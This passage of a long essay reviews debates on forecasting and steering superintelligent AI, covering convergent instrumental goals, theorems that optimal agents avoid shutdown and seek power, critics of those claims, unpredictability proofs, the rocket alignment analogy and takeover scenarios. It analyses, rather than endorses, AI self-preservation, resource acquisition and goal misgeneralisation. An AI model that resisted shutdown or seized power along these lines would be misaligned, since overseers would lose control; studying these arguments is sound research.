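Yudkowsky's chapter had already given an example of how the condition could fail. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard proposed that machines learn to recognise human happiness from faces, voices and body language, and treat it as their reward. While such a machine is weak, it can produce smiles only by pleasing people, so it does well in every test. A far more powerful machine might be able to get the same reward by covering the galaxy with tiny pictures of smiling faces. Hibbard disputed Yudkowsky's reasoning and had by then revised the proposal. The example still shows that a forecaster can know exactly what the designers wanted and get the outcome completely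 wrong.

The second approach is inheritance. A digital mind copied in great detail from a particular human brain might keep that person's motivations even after improvements made it superintelligent. Bostrom advised caution because the copying or the later improvements could corrupt those motivations. Even if the copy were perfect, the way people behave with roughly human abilities is limited evidence of what one of them would do with vastly greater abilities.

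### Convergent instrumental goals

With Bostrom's third approach, we can predict some of an agent's subgoals while knowing almost nothing about its final goal. The approach assumes that some things are useful for almost any purpose, as money is for people, and that a sufficiently intelligent agent will see this. These subgoals are called convergent instrumental goals. The computer scientist Stephen Omohundro had described similar tendencies in 2008 as "drives". Bostrom thought this word was misleading, because filing a tax return is a fairly convergent goal for people but nobody has a drive to do it.

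He discussed five such goals and gave exceptions to each.

| Goal | Why it would usually help | When it might not |
|---|---|---|
| Survival | An agent that still exists can keep working on its final goal | An agent that can copy itself has less reason to protect any one copy |
| Keeping its final goals | A future self with the same goals will go on pursuing them | Adopting a new goal may win the trust of possible partners |
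| Better thinking | It leads to better decisions | Good advice may be available more cheaply |
| Better technology | It gets more from the same materials and energy | It may cost more to develop than it is worth |
| Resources | Matter and energy can serve almost any purpose | Rivals may already hold them |

The sea squirt does better with less thinking. Its larva swims until it finds a suitable rock, attaches itself permanently and then digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs.

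Bostrom's boldest claim was that a superintelligence with a modest goal might keep gathering resources after it seemed to have enough. If it could build spacecraft that copy themselves, it could reach a large part of the observable universe by launching just one. Even an agent that cared only about its home planet could use material from elsewhere to defend it. An agent whose only goal was to make 32 paperclips could use more resources to check repeatedly that it had made 32. Each check would be worth less than the one before, but the agent would keep checking as long as it had no better use for the resources and didn't have to give up anything it cared about.

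Bostrom cautioned that this approach can predict a superintelligence's subgoals, such as acquiring resources, but not how it would pursue them. It might use methods that nobody has thought of, possibly based on physics that nobody has discovered. He also admitted that he did not fully understand how the argument changes when several superintelligences compete.

### A mathematical version

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, tested the idea in a simplified world called a Markov decision process. Their world has a finite number of states, and in each one the agent chooses an action that leads to another state, sometimes with an element of chance. A reward function gives every state a number, and an optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that collects as much reward as possible.

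Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals. For a state *s*, they measure it as

POWER(*s*, γ) = ((1 − γ)/γ) × E[*V*\*(*s*, γ) − *R*(*s*)].

Here *V*\* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from *s*, and *R*(*s*) is the part it gets for being in *s*. E is the average over the reward functions the agent might have. The number γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

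Suppose each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in a dead end gets 1/2 on average, while an agent that can choose between two states and stay in the better one gets 2/3. With *n* states to choose from, the average is *n*/(*n* + 1). In this sense, having more options gives the agent more power.

The main theorems rest on swapping rewards between states. Imagine an agent that cares only about its long-run average reward and can end up in any of 100 states, one of which is "off". If each state has a different reward, 99% of the possible ways to shuffle those rewards put the highest one on a state other than "off", so the best policy avoids shutdown. The agent needs no fear of death or other human motive for this to hold. Turner and colleagues apply the argument to the video game Pac-Man, where a player who stays alive can reach thousands of situations, while getting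 caught by a ghost leaves only one. Avoiding the ghosts is best under most reward functions, even though most of them look nothing like the game's own scoring.

The theorems cover optimal policies in finite worlds, and real AI systems are rarely optimal. They also weight every shuffle equally, which designers will not do. Turner and colleagues acknowledge both limits and add that they don't yet understand when an agent that seeks power will take it from others. They expect the main conclusions to hold more widely but haven't proved this.

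The action that leads to more power is also not always the one more likely to be optimal. Turner's later *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) gives an example in which one action leads to a state with a power of 3/4 and is optimal with probability 1/3, while another leads to a state with a power of 2/3 and is optimal with probability 2/3. Similarly, a hub airport offers the most onward flights, but going there is a detour for anyone who can fly direct.

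### Critics of convergence

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, points out that Bostrom's thesis conflates the claim that having resources would help an agent achieve its goals with the claim that the agent will pursue resources. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but most don't try to become billionaires because the attempt would take too much time and would probably fail.

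To test the second claim, Gallow imagines a superintelligence called Sia whose desires are drawn at random from all possible desires. For any two options with different expected consequences, Sia is as likely to prefer the first as the second. If it has three options, each has at least a 25% chance of being chosen, so none can have more than a 50% chance. On these assumptions, nobody could be confident that Sia would gather resources in such a choice.

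One of the three biases Gallow finds is that Sia leans towards options that leave less to chance. If an option could lead to four equally likely worlds, Sia values it by averaging its feelings about all four, so the good and the bad partly cancel. Nothing cancels when an option has one certain result, so such an option is more often the best available, and also more often the worst. This bias might work against improving its own mind, one of Bostrom's five goals, since Sia can't be sure what it would do afterwards.

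Sia also leans towards keeping its desires. Suppose Sia can choose between two prizes if it keeps its desires, but will certainly take the first prize if it changes them. Changing them is the better plan only if Sia prefers that outcome to both of the outcomes it could choose by keeping them. If Sia's feelings about all three outcomes come from the same distribution, keeping its desires is the better plan two times in three.

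Finally, Sia leans towards choices that leave more choices for later. This agrees with the work of Turner and colleagues, and it answers an objection to Gallow's equal odds. Suppose getting money makes nine plans possible and going without money leaves one. Each plan may be as likely as any other to be the best, but nine of the ten begin with getting money. Gallow accepts this reasoning but disagrees with Bostrom about whether resources or survival lead to more choices in the decisions a superintelligence would face. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can choose safety, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if Sia survives, face the same choice again. A preference for later choices makes Sia more likely to play.

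In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow said that people who dislike his random draw should say which distribution of desires they would use instead. That is a fair demand, but neither Gallow's draw nor the shuffling of rewards describes the systems that people will build, because no company will choose an AI's goals by lottery. Gallow grants the random draw for the sake of argument and ends by calling for empirical work on what desires, if any, future AI systems are likely to have.

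Thorstad (2024), in *What power-seeking theorems do not show*, makes the same point about designers and adds that an agent that pursues some power may not pursue enough to disempower humanity. Thorstad has many uses for money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Anyone who predicts a catastrophe must therefore argue that a superintelligence would lack such restraints or that they would be too weak, whereas Bostrom's orthogonality thesis implies only that such a mind is possible.

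Philosophers have also questioned the reasoning behind particular items. Gallow considers goal preservation the most plausible of the five, but in *A timing problem for instrumental convergence*, Helena Ward, Jen Semler and a third philosopher argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require it. They reason that the demand to take the means to your goals applies only to goals you have, so it no longer applies to a goal you have dropped. This may show that an agent that drops a goal isn't irrational, but it is a weaker objection to the forecast that agents will preserve their goals, because an agent that plans ahead using its present goals will usually foresee that dropping them would leave them unachieved. In *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, Sharadin argues that Bostrom needs an account of what it is to "promote" a goal and that two leading accounts don't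 support his conclusion.

The third approach therefore works best for forecasting agents with open-ended goals, long-range plans, easy access to resources and few scruples. For other agents, it predicts a tendency, often a slight one.

### Yampolskiy's proof

The chess argument concedes that a weaker player can't predict the moves. Yampolskiy (2019), in *Unpredictability of AI*, tried to prove this for superintelligence in general. He claims that nobody can "precisely and consistently" predict the specific actions of a smarter-than-human system, even if they know its final goals. He argues by contradiction:

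1. Suppose a person could accurately predict a superintelligence's decisions.
2. That person could then make the same decisions.
3. So the person would be as smart as the superintelligence.
4. But a superintelligence is by definition smarter than any person, so the supposition is false.

The proof resembles Popper's argument that predicting a discovery amounts to making it. The second step is convincing for games, because anyone who could predict Deep Blue's moves could play just as well by copying them.

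The third step is weaker, because matching a system's decisions doesn't require having its abilities. You could predict Stockfish's moves by running a second copy with the same settings, and you would win a lot of games that way, but you would not have become a great chess player. To avoid this counterexample, the proof has to be about people working without such help. It then says nothing against running a program under test, which is one of the main ways in which engineers predict what software will do. (Running a copy of a superintelligence could be as dangerous as running the original, so this gap in the proof does not provide a safe method.)

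The proof also doesn't account for how long a prediction takes. Vinge's "weak superhumanity" was a human mind running very fast. Given enough years, an ordinary person might work out every decision such a mind had made, but only long after it had acted.

The word "consistently" narrows the conclusion further. A person could predict 990 of a superintelligence's 1,000 decisions without being as smart as it, if the other ten were the brilliant ones. So the proof rules out predicting every decision, but not predicting most of them. Yampolskiy accepts that statistical forecasts can still do better than chance.

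He also reviews what might remain predictable. Even a superintelligence probably couldn't turn lead into gold without nuclear reactions. Physicists have studied cellular automata, grids of cells that change according to simple rules, where the only way to find out what every cell will do is to run the whole process. In some of them, a simpler rule still predicts the large-scale pattern. Yampolskiy counts instrumental goals as predictable too, and says that all sufficiently intelligent agents will converge on them. Bostrom's claim was weaker because it allowed for exceptions, and Gallow's results count against Yampolskiy's version.

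Knowing the outcome may not be enough. In chess only the result counts, so it doesn't matter if Stockfish sacrifices a knight to win. But Yampolskiy notes that any desirable state of the world can be reached by countless paths, most of them unsafe. Someone who was certain that a superintelligence would eliminate a disease would still want to know whether its method would harm the patients.

Yampolskiy concludes that AI can never be completely safe. That follows only if safety depends on predicting each action, but sometimes it is enough to know something that is true of all of them. Stockfish's programmers don't know its next move, but they know it will be legal, because they wrote the program to choose only among legal moves. Yampolskiy also cites Rice's theorem, by which no general method can determine, for every possible program, whether it will behave in a given way. People can still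 prove things about a particular program that they have designed with the proof in mind. It is harder to prove that an AI will be harmless to people, because harmlessness, unlike legality in chess, has no exact definition.

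## 2006 to 2018: the rocket analogy and the case for choosing a destination

Stockfish's programmers can be sure its moves will be legal because they designed it that way. Yudkowsky built a general argument on this kind of certainty in the "Prediction and design" section of his 2006 chapter. He asked how we can predict what artificial intelligences will do, then admitted that he had deliberately made the question unanswerable. It covers every AI that anyone might build, and Rice's theorem rules out a general answer, but engineers only have to predict the design they choose.

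### Unpredictable programs and reliable chips

The limit on predicting programs comes from the halting problem, which is to work out whether a program will eventually stop or run forever. In 1936 Alan Turing proved that no method gives the right answer for every program. A modern version of the proof has four steps:

1. Suppose somebody has written a program called Checker, which can examine any program and its input and always reports correctly whether the program will stop.
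2. A programmer could then write a second program, Contrary, whose input is the text of any program. Contrary runs Checker to find out whether that program would stop when given its own text. If the answer is yes, Contrary runs forever. If the answer is no, Contrary stops.
3. The programmer gives Contrary its own text. If Checker reports that Contrary will stop, it runs forever. If Checker reports that it will run forever, it stops.
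4. Checker is wrong in both cases, so nobody can have written it.

This limit applies even to multiplication. Adding instructions for multiplying two numbers to the end of any program produces a new program that multiplies only if the original eventually stops. So a method that could tell, for every program, whether it multiplies correctly would also solve the halting problem.

Nevertheless, billions of computer chips multiply reliably. According to Yudkowsky, this is because engineers deliberately use designs they can understand. A chip designer starts from a procedure much like the long multiplication taught in school and builds a circuit that carries it out, rather than picking a circuit at random and then checking whether it multiplies.

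Civil engineers do the same with bridges. They can't say whether an arbitrary heap of steel would carry a 30-ton lorry, but they can design one bridge that will. They also have a safety margin, because they only need to show that the bridge will hold at least 30 tons, not calculate the exact weight at which it would collapse. Yudkowsky warned that proving even this looser claim may take much of the same theory as the exact calculation. It is also unclear what a safety margin would be for an AI. An engineer can design a bridge for 60 tons and let only 30 tons onto it, but nobody has a comparable measure of how intelligent an AI with a given set of goals can safely be.

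Yudkowsky contrasted civil engineers with alchemists, who expected a sequence of chemicals to turn lead into gold but could not say why it shouldn't turn gold into lead. He thought some early neural network researchers were closer to the alchemists, because they expected their networks to be intelligent without knowing how. Neural networks later worked far better than this comparison suggests. But he was mainly worried about researchers who get an AI to work without understanding it and then assume it will be friendly. The success of neural networks makes that mistake easier. He thought not knowing how to build a friendly AI was not deadly in itself, as long as people knew they were ignorant.

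In *Shaping the intelligence explosion* (2009), Anna Salamon, who had recently joined the Singularity Institute (now MIRI), applied the bridge example directly to minds. She argued that possible minds are too varied to predict as a group, but that AI designers, like bridge builders, don't have to predict every possibility. They need only find one mind that they can predict and that will reliably do what they want. They have to find it before an intelligence explosion starts, because trying to control one already underway would be like trying to control an atomic bomb as it explodes. Salamon thought designers should do this by building an AI that wants to achieve the right goal and uses all of its intelligence to pursue it, not by caging the AI.

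Salamon's one prediction about nearly all possible minds was that an uncontrolled intelligence explosion would probably destroy us. She reasoned that a powerful AI would rearrange matter to suit its goals, and that few arrangements include people. This argument has the same weaknesses as other arguments from convergent instrumental goals, but her case for careful design doesn't depend on it, because someone with no idea what most minds would do has little reason to switch on one chosen at random.

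### How AI came to be compared with a rocket

The rocket comparison appeared at the end of 2015 in *Safety engineering, target selection, and alignment theory*, which Nate Soares wrote for MIRI's website. The Future of Life Institute republished it two days later. Soares imagined a civilisation that learned to fly before it had calculus or any theory of how moons and planets move, and asked what work it would have to do to land people on the moon. He divided this work into several kinds, each with a counterpart in AI.

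| Kind of work | For a moon landing | For AI |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Build a rocket that reaches space | Build systems that solve a wider range of problems |
| Safety engineering | Strong materials, escape systems, life support | Software that people can inspect and that fails gracefully |
| Target selection | Choose where to land | Decide what to use a powerful AI for |
| Alignment | Work out a trajectory that ends there | Work out how to direct a powerful AI at a chosen goal |
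| Strategy | Keep a space race from starting a war | Build coalitions and coordinate between countries |

Soares was mostly concerned with alignment. Pointing the rocket's nose at the moon and launching would not work, because a rocket's path through space is curved and the civilisation in his analogy can only describe straight ones. A pilot on board to correct the course would steer towards the wrong path. Soares proposed that the civilisation's researchers start with an easier question, such as how fast and at what angle to fire a cannonball so that it orbits a perfectly round, airless Earth. Anyone who can't answer that question isn't ready to aim at the moon, even though nobody plans to fire rockets out of cannons.

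For AI, MIRI proposed a similar test. If you had an extremely powerful computer with internet access, an automated factory and plenty of money, could you program it to reliably make as much diamond as possible? Nobody especially wants that much diamond, but Soares thought that being able to aim an AI at any simple goal would be a large part of the problem, and harder than the remaining step of aiming it at the right one. He wrote that target selection was important but was not MIRI's main focus.

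Max Tegmark put more weight on the destination, and his *Superintelligence survey* (2017), which promoted his book *Life 3.0*, most clearly states the idea that we should choose the future and not just forecast it. He argued that people should ask what they want to happen and then try to create it, instead of passively asking what will happen, as if the future were already settled. A few weeks later he told PRI, an American public radio organisation, that speculating about exactly what would happen was less interesting than asking what people could do now to make the outcome as good as possible. He added that people are very unlikely to get the future they want if they have no idea what it is.

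He combined this argument with the rocket analogy in a 2018 TED talk. According to a transcript on Amara, a subtitling website, he credited the comparison to Jaan Tallinn, an investor and fellow co-founder of the Future of Life Institute. (Soares had thanked Yudkowsky for the idea behind his own version.) Tallinn's point was that besides making a technology powerful, people have to work out how to steer it and where they want to go. Tegmark organised his talk around power, steering and destination, and called the destination "the elephant in the room that almost nobody talks about".

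Yudkowsky returned to the problem of aiming in *The Rocket Alignment Problem*, a dialogue published in October 2018. Its heroine, Beth, works on the theory of rocket trajectories in a world where nobody has invented calculus yet. She worries that nobody knows which way to point a rocket so that it reaches the moon, though a visitor, Alfonso, assumes she is worried about bad weather or enemies who might misuse rockets. Choosing a landing site wouldn't help Beth, because she couldn't aim at any site.

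Rocket engineers have to do a great deal of forecasting to program a course, and none of these writers claimed that programming replaces forecasting. Engineers can skip the baseline forecast of where the rocket would drift if nobody steered, but they need conditional forecasts of how it would move if its engine burned for a given time in a given direction.

### How a rocket reaches its target

While the engine is burning, a rocket's guidance computer repeats a short cycle:

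1. Sensors measure how the rocket is accelerating and turning, and the computer adds up these measurements to estimate its position and velocity.
2. The computer works out the velocity that the rocket would need, at its present position, to coast to the target. It then subtracts the actual velocity, which gives the velocity still to be gained: *v*(gain) = *v*(required) − *v*(actual).
3. It turns the engine so that the thrust reduces this difference.
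4. It measures again, and shuts the engine down when the difference reaches zero.

The computer can correct the rocket's course without identifying why it strayed. A gust of wind and a weak engine both appear as a difference in velocity, and the computer responds to both in the same way. A commenter on *Superintelligence is not omniscience* makes a similar point about the weather. People forecast it as well as they can, but they also find ways to handle whatever comes.

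Feedback removes the need to forecast disturbances, but the second step still depends on the laws of motion, which the computer uses to calculate the velocity the target requires. It also depends on somebody having stated the target in numbers.

Corrections are cheapest when they come early. Suppose a spacecraft starts a three-day trip to the moon with a sideways error of 1 metre per second. Ignoring gravity, it will miss its target by about 260 kilometres. If the whole trip takes time *T* and the crew correct a sideways error *e* at time *t*, they have to change the spacecraft's velocity by

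*e* × *T* / (*T* − *t*).

Halfway through the trip, they need a correction of 2 metres per second, because they have to cancel the drift and make up the lost ground. Three hours before arrival, they need one of 24. Apollo 11's planners allowed for four corrections on the way to the moon, and its crew made only one.

Even a moon rocket flies partly without feedback of this kind. The first stage of the Saturn V, which launched Apollo 11, followed a tilt schedule that engineers had loaded beforehand. The rocket began steering towards its target only after that stage had dropped away, so for the first few minutes the engineers relied on having predicted the flight well enough.

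### Where AI differs from a rocket

People wrote the rocket's guidance program and can read it. This does not prevent every failure. In 1996 the first Ariane 5 broke up less than a minute after launch because its engineers had reused software from the slower Ariane 4, and a number grew too large for the space set aside for it. But investigators could read the program and explained the failure within weeks.

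Developers don't write out the behaviour of a modern AI model in this way. They start with billions of adjustable numbers, measure how well the model performs, and repeatedly change the numbers to improve it. *A transcription of the TED talk by Eliezer Yudkowsky*, from 2023, describes this as nudging "giant, inscrutable matrices" until they inexplicably start working. Automated design can produce odd results on a small scale too. A participant in *Designing technology is a special case of prediction*, an online discussion, recalled a computer-designed circuit in which a few components were not connected to the rest but still helped the circuit to work.

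So developers specify a test, but they may not know what the model learned to pass it. In a 2023 essay, Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum imagine a robot trained to find a red square in a labyrinth. Its designers believe it has learned to solve labyrinths, but it has learned to prefer red ground. When it is deployed and has access to red paint, it paints the ground red. How often real models go wrong like this is an empirical question that researchers have studied intensively since 2023. But Yudkowsky's explanation of why chips are reliable doesn't apply to trained models, because nobody chose the models' inner workings to be easy to understand.

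Alignment research also lacked a basic theory, and Soares thought in 2015 that it was still at the stage of asking what calculus is. Some critics concluded that the work was premature, since medieval Chinese rocket makers could not usefully have designed safety systems for a Saturn V. One reply is that the rocket makers could have worked on calculus and gravity, which would have been hard but much easier than designing for a rocket nobody could yet imagine. This reply works only if there is a theory of minds to find and it would apply to whatever AI people eventually build. Newton's laws apply to every rocket, but a theory of agents whose goals are written by programmers may explain little about a system that developers have trained.

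A moon mission also usually involves one rocket, whereas several companies and countries are building advanced AI at once. One dangerous superintelligence could ruin the plans of all the other builders, while a badly aimed rocket doesn't send other rockets off course. If five builders each had an independent 90% chance of aiming correctly, the chance that all five did would be about 59%. Competition can also make each builder less careful. Soares recognized this in 2015 and advised that a country in a space race should consult strategists as well as engineers.

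A rocket doesn't redesign its guidance computer in flight, but in an intelligence explosion, AI systems build better AI systems. The designers might understand the first system well and the tenth much less. In Yudkowsky's dialogue, Beth works on a similar puzzle about how to fire a cannonball so that it keeps returning to its starting position and repeating its path. This is a playful counterpart to an AI whose successors keep the same goal. Tegmark likewise said in his TED talk that machines have to understand, adopt and retain our goals. Bostrom argues that agents tend to preserve their goals, which is reassuring if the first system has the right goal and alarming if its goal is subtly wrong.

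Apollo's astronauts all wanted to land on the moon and return, but people may not agree on where a superintelligence should go. When Tegmark's institute asked people what they wanted from a future with superintelligence, it found broad support for spreading life into the cosmos but, he said, "total disagreement" about the role of humans. The rocket analogy doesn't settle this. Soares noted that a lunar lander might need to change its landing site at the last minute as new information came in, and he expected people to leave some ethical questions about AI to the future. So people needn't agree on a complete destination before launch if they can still change course afterwards.

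### When a failed launch cannot be repeated

Feedback helps only while someone can still correct the course. Tegmark pointed out in 2018 that people have mostly managed technology by learning from mistakes, as when they invented fire and then the fire extinguisher. He thought this was a poor strategy for nuclear weapons or for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans at every intellectual task, because there might be no second chance. He preferred NASA's approach before Apollo 11, when engineers systematically thought through everything that could go wrong. However, only the landing itself was new for NASA, since two earlier crews had already flown around the moon and returned.

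The disagreement sharpened in April 2023, when SpaceX first launched its giant Starship rocket and it blew up before reaching orbit. *The rocket alignment problem part 2* describes how Yudkowsky used the failure to argue about AI. He meant that Elon Musk, SpaceX's chief executive, probably could not have succeeded if he had needed to on the first attempt, and that people would need to succeed on the first attempt with superhuman AI. Many readers thought he was criticising SpaceX for failing, and objected that the company could accept losing an uncrewed rocket and had chosen to learn by trying.

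One commenter accepted, for the sake of argument, that launching a powerful AI without losing control is exactly as hard as flying a record-breaking rocket perfectly on its first attempt, but still disputed the conclusion. The commenter argued that the important question is how much more it costs to succeed the first time. An extra 10% would be manageable, but a tenfold increase would create a hard political problem, because the builders would have to slow down while cheaper rivals went ahead. The failed launch provides little evidence about this cost, since SpaceX wasn't trying hard to avoid failure.

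Another commenter replied that new and complicated designs almost never work the first time, however much money people spend beforehand, because engineers need feedback. The first commenter agreed that they need it, but pointed out that they can still experiment beforehand even if they can't retry after a failure. A rocket company that could launch only once could still test its engines on the ground and fly smaller rockets. AI developers can likewise experiment on weaker systems.

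This distinction considerably weakens the first-attempt argument but doesn't defeat it. Tests on weaker systems are useful only if their results carry over to stronger ones. Engine test results carry over because engineers know which physical quantities change with size and how. No equally good theory relates a model that can't overpower its developers to one that can. The post does mention that well-behaved AI systems might be nearly as powerful as the first one that goes wrong, and strong enough to contain it. People could then recover from the failure and learn from it.

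Starship also shows how builders behave under less pressure. According to the post, SpaceX launched without its intended launch pad because nobody wanted to wait, even though it was hardly in a race. Debris and dust from the wrecked pad spread much further than expected, and the American aviation regulator grounded the rocket.

### Whether the target is small

Yudkowsky has also used the rocket to argue that a good outcome won't happen by default. The moon is a small target in the sky, so people who launch a rocket without knowing how to aim it will almost certainly miss. The moon covers about one part in 200,000 of the sky, but nobody knows what share of the AI systems that developers might plausibly produce would turn out well, and we can't estimate that share from the size of the moon.

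Some critics argue that an AI's values are much more robust to mistakes than a rocket's trajectory, so alignment is an easier target than the moon. Models learn from a vast amount of human writing, and developers can train them further on people's judgements of their behaviour. More capable models are also better at predicting what people want. If so, part of the alignment problem gets easier as AI improves, whereas a larger engine doesn't by itself make the moon easier to hit.

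An AI could get better at understanding human wishes without becoming more inclined to fulfil them. Tegmark told PRI that anyone with children knows this, because children can understand their parents' goals perfectly well and not adopt them. The critics' argument therefore depends on training on human judgements shaping a model's goals as well as its knowledge. They may be right that it does, but the rocket analogy provides no evidence either way.

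How small the target is also depends on what counts as hitting it. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that one could aim for any outcome in which humans are not extinct, or insist on a permanent utopia for everyone. Far more possible systems would meet the first standard than the second, so people who disagree about whether alignment is easy or nearly impossible may have different targets in mind.

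Yudkowsky and his critics also disagree about how people misjudge difficult projects. Yudkowsky has said that somebody building a rocket for the first time will surely be wrong about something, but it would be surprising if the mistake made the rocket go twice as high on half the fuel. Critics reply that somebody planning a spacecraft might foresee the destructive heat of re-entry but not the invention of heat-resistant tiles, which would make their estimate too pessimistic. Both kinds of mistake happen, and finding out which is more common in AI requires studying AI itself.

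### Whether a safe design already requires prediction

Yudkowsky and Salamon offered design as a way around the problem of predicting AI. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that design also requires prediction. They describe all work on AI safety as aiming to build systems whose results fall within some target set, such as the outcomes in which humanity survives. To know that a design is safe, you have to know that its results will fall within that set. They call this the prediction problem and consider it more fundamental than alignment.

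They anticipate the answer that knowing an AI's goals is enough, as it is when a novice expects to lose to a chess engine. In their view, that answer only moves the difficulty, whichever of three things people mean by an AI's goals:

- If its goals are just a summary of what it tends to do, in the sense that rabbits want carrots because they tend to eat them, then knowing the goals already requires knowing the behaviour.
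- If its goals are whatever it learned in training, somebody still has to find out what it learned, as with the robot and the red paint.
- If engineers wrote the goals into the system and know what they are, then the prediction problem is solved. But nobody knows how to do this for the kind of AI that companies are building.

The first of these charges is too strong, since people can use past behaviour as evidence about future behaviour without circular reasoning. Someone who has watched rabbits for years can predict what they will do with a carrot. Such evidence is less reliable when conditions change, which is a serious problem for predicting an AI that acquires powers it never had in testing.

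In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues used the halting problem to prove that no single procedure can decide, for every program and every input, whether the program will harm people. The reason is much the same as with multiplication, since one can imagine an AI that runs some other program and starts hurting people if that program ever stops. Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum don't base their case on the halting problem. They observe, as Yudkowsky did about chips, that by the same reasoning no procedure can decide whether an arbitrary program will behave like a calculator, and yet people make good calculators.

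Their own argument is meant to apply even to a single, carefully chosen AI:

1. No intelligent system can predict with certainty the result of its own deliberation before it has deliberated.
2. If a procedure could predict whether a very intelligent AI would stay within the target set, the AI could run the procedure on itself and so predict the results of its own deliberation with certainty.
3. Therefore no such procedure exists.

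The second premise assumes that the procedure is simpler than the AI, so the AI can use it. They consider a checker that is more complex than the AI but not intelligent, and an AI that cannot run the checker. Neither is impossible, but they doubt that anyone knows how to build either.

Another problem with the argument is that predicting an outcome is different from predicting a decision. A prisoner in a locked cell can spend all evening deliberating about whether to read or sleep and still be practically certain that she will be in the cell at midnight. If a design made a harmful result impossible whatever the AI decided, the AI could know this and still have plenty to think about. The distinction matters less for a superintelligence acting freely in the world, because its decisions would determine most of what happened.

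Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that the argument fails against merely probable predictions. People often predict their own choices with high confidence, for example that they won't have ice cream for dinner. So the argument counts at most against provably safe AI. With so much at stake, they want any estimate of the probability of harm to come with a proven margin of error, and they know of no way to provide one.

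They also suspect that reliable control of an AI would require something as complex as the AI. They cite the good regulator theorem, a 1970 result that any good controller of a system must be a model of that system. But a model can leave a lot out. A thermostat keeps a room at 20 degrees by measuring only the temperature, without modeling the air currents. How detailed the model must be depends on what the controller has to control. A controller that only kept an AI within a fixed budget of computing power could be much simpler than the AI, but one that had to judge the long-run effects of the AI's advice probably could not.

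The best reply to the whole objection is that design requires prediction, but not very much of it. One participant in *Designing technology is a special case of prediction* wrote that the effort was doomed because the point of building an AGI is that we don't know what it will do. Another answered that friendly AI means being able to predict various things about an AI, not everything. Yudkowsky gives an example in *Belief in Intelligence*. When a friend drives him to the airport, he can predict that they will arrive even if he can't predict a single turn and doesn't know where in the city they start.

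But he does have to know that his friend is trying to reach the airport and can drive. People know this about their friends because they have human minds too and have known them a long time. Chip designers know what a multiplier will do because they built it from parts they understand. Developers of trained AI have neither advantage, so the reply is a much better defense of the idea of choosing a safe design than of the way companies now build AI.

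Kuhn and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept a different kind of choice. They argue that if nobody can show that a superhuman AI will be safe, the burden of proof falls on those who want to build it, and safety research should turn to preventing AGI. Safety researchers would then have to distinguish dangerous research from harmless research, which the two don't expect anyone to do neatly, and find ways to enforce the limits. They suggest that providers of computing power might one day screen customers' requests, as some laboratories already screen orders for dangerous DNA. They admit that none of the political options is appealing, and that stricter rules would give people more reason to evade them. Their recommendation also depends on a conditional forecast, that restrictions on AI would work imperfectly but well enough to reduce the danger greatly, as they believe political pressure has done with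 the spread of nuclear weapons.

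## 2003 to 2025: the reply that steering needs a forecast, and how much of one

Anyone who wants to restrict AI to make it less dangerous is comparing two futures, one with the restrictions and one without. The economist Robin Hanson, who questioned Vinge's wall in 1998, thinks people should begin by studying the future without them. The Future of Life Institute's *Robin Hanson on The Age of Em* (2016) quotes him arguing that a forecast of that future, which he calls a "no-action baseline", helps people work out what they might change.

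Engineers planning a flood wall need to forecast how high the river would rise without one. The programmers of a moon rocket can skip this kind of forecast only because nobody is considering leaving the engine off. When doing nothing is a real option, the baseline forecast is the conditional forecast for that option. Hanson is therefore right that the decision requires a baseline forecast, but the engineers also need to know whether the wall would hold.

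### A whole society from one assumption

In *The Age of Em*, Hanson (2016) tried to show how much we can infer from standard theory about a future that many people call unknowable. An em, short for emulation, is a computer model of a particular human brain, which engineers would make by scanning the brain's cells and their connections. It would think and feel much as that person did, but its owner could copy it or run it faster. Hanson assumes that ems become cheap, perhaps within a century. He then applies standard results from economics, physics and other fields to many parts of life and combines the conclusions into one consistent picture.

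To get definite results, he had to add other assumptions, such as competitive markets, little regulation and ems that are hard to modify. In an interview with Andy Fitch, *So Here I Am, a Traveler to the Future*, he compares this to looking for lost keys under the lamppost. He also describes the new society after it has settled down, not the transition to it, because the settled state is easier to analyse. This makes the book less useful for steering, since people would have the most influence during the transition.

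Hanson's prediction about wages shows how the method works. Suppose an em does work worth $100 an hour and costs $10 an hour to run. Its owner and every competitor can profit by making more copies, and the added workers push the wage down towards $10. He expects nearly all wages to end up within about a factor of four of the cost of running an em. Ordinary people couldn't live on such wages, but he thinks they could live comfortably on their investments.

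He also predicts that the economy would double roughly every month. In a talk also called *The Age of Em*, he extrapolates this from past growth. Foragers' economies doubled about every 250,000 years, farmers' about every 1,000, and the industrial economy about every 15. Growth sped up by a factor of 250 with farming and by about 67 with industry. On these rounded figures, another jump of the same size would cut the doubling time to between three weeks and three months. The book's range is a week to a month. Two earlier jumps are very little evidence for a third, and Hanson calls the method a weak clue. He also has a second estimate, based on how quickly factories could reproduce their own equipment.

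Hanson doesn't claim that all this will happen. Fitch notes that the book puts the odds of a completely accurate forecast at less than one in a thousand. Hanson expects his analysis to be useful for at least 30% of future situations if his key assumptions hold, and for at least 10% without assuming that they hold. If the analysis were useless whenever the assumptions failed, those two figures would imply about a one-in-three chance that the assumptions hold.

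In *What's Wrong in Robin Hanson's The Age of Em*, the economist Bryan Caplan (2016) argues that employers would copy the most docile people they could find, "humble workaholics" with hardly any personal life, so Hanson's analogies between ems and ordinary people would mostly fail. He also thinks zoning laws, scarce resources and many other bottlenecks would prevent the economy from doubling every month. He would be amazed if ems even doubled its annual growth rate.

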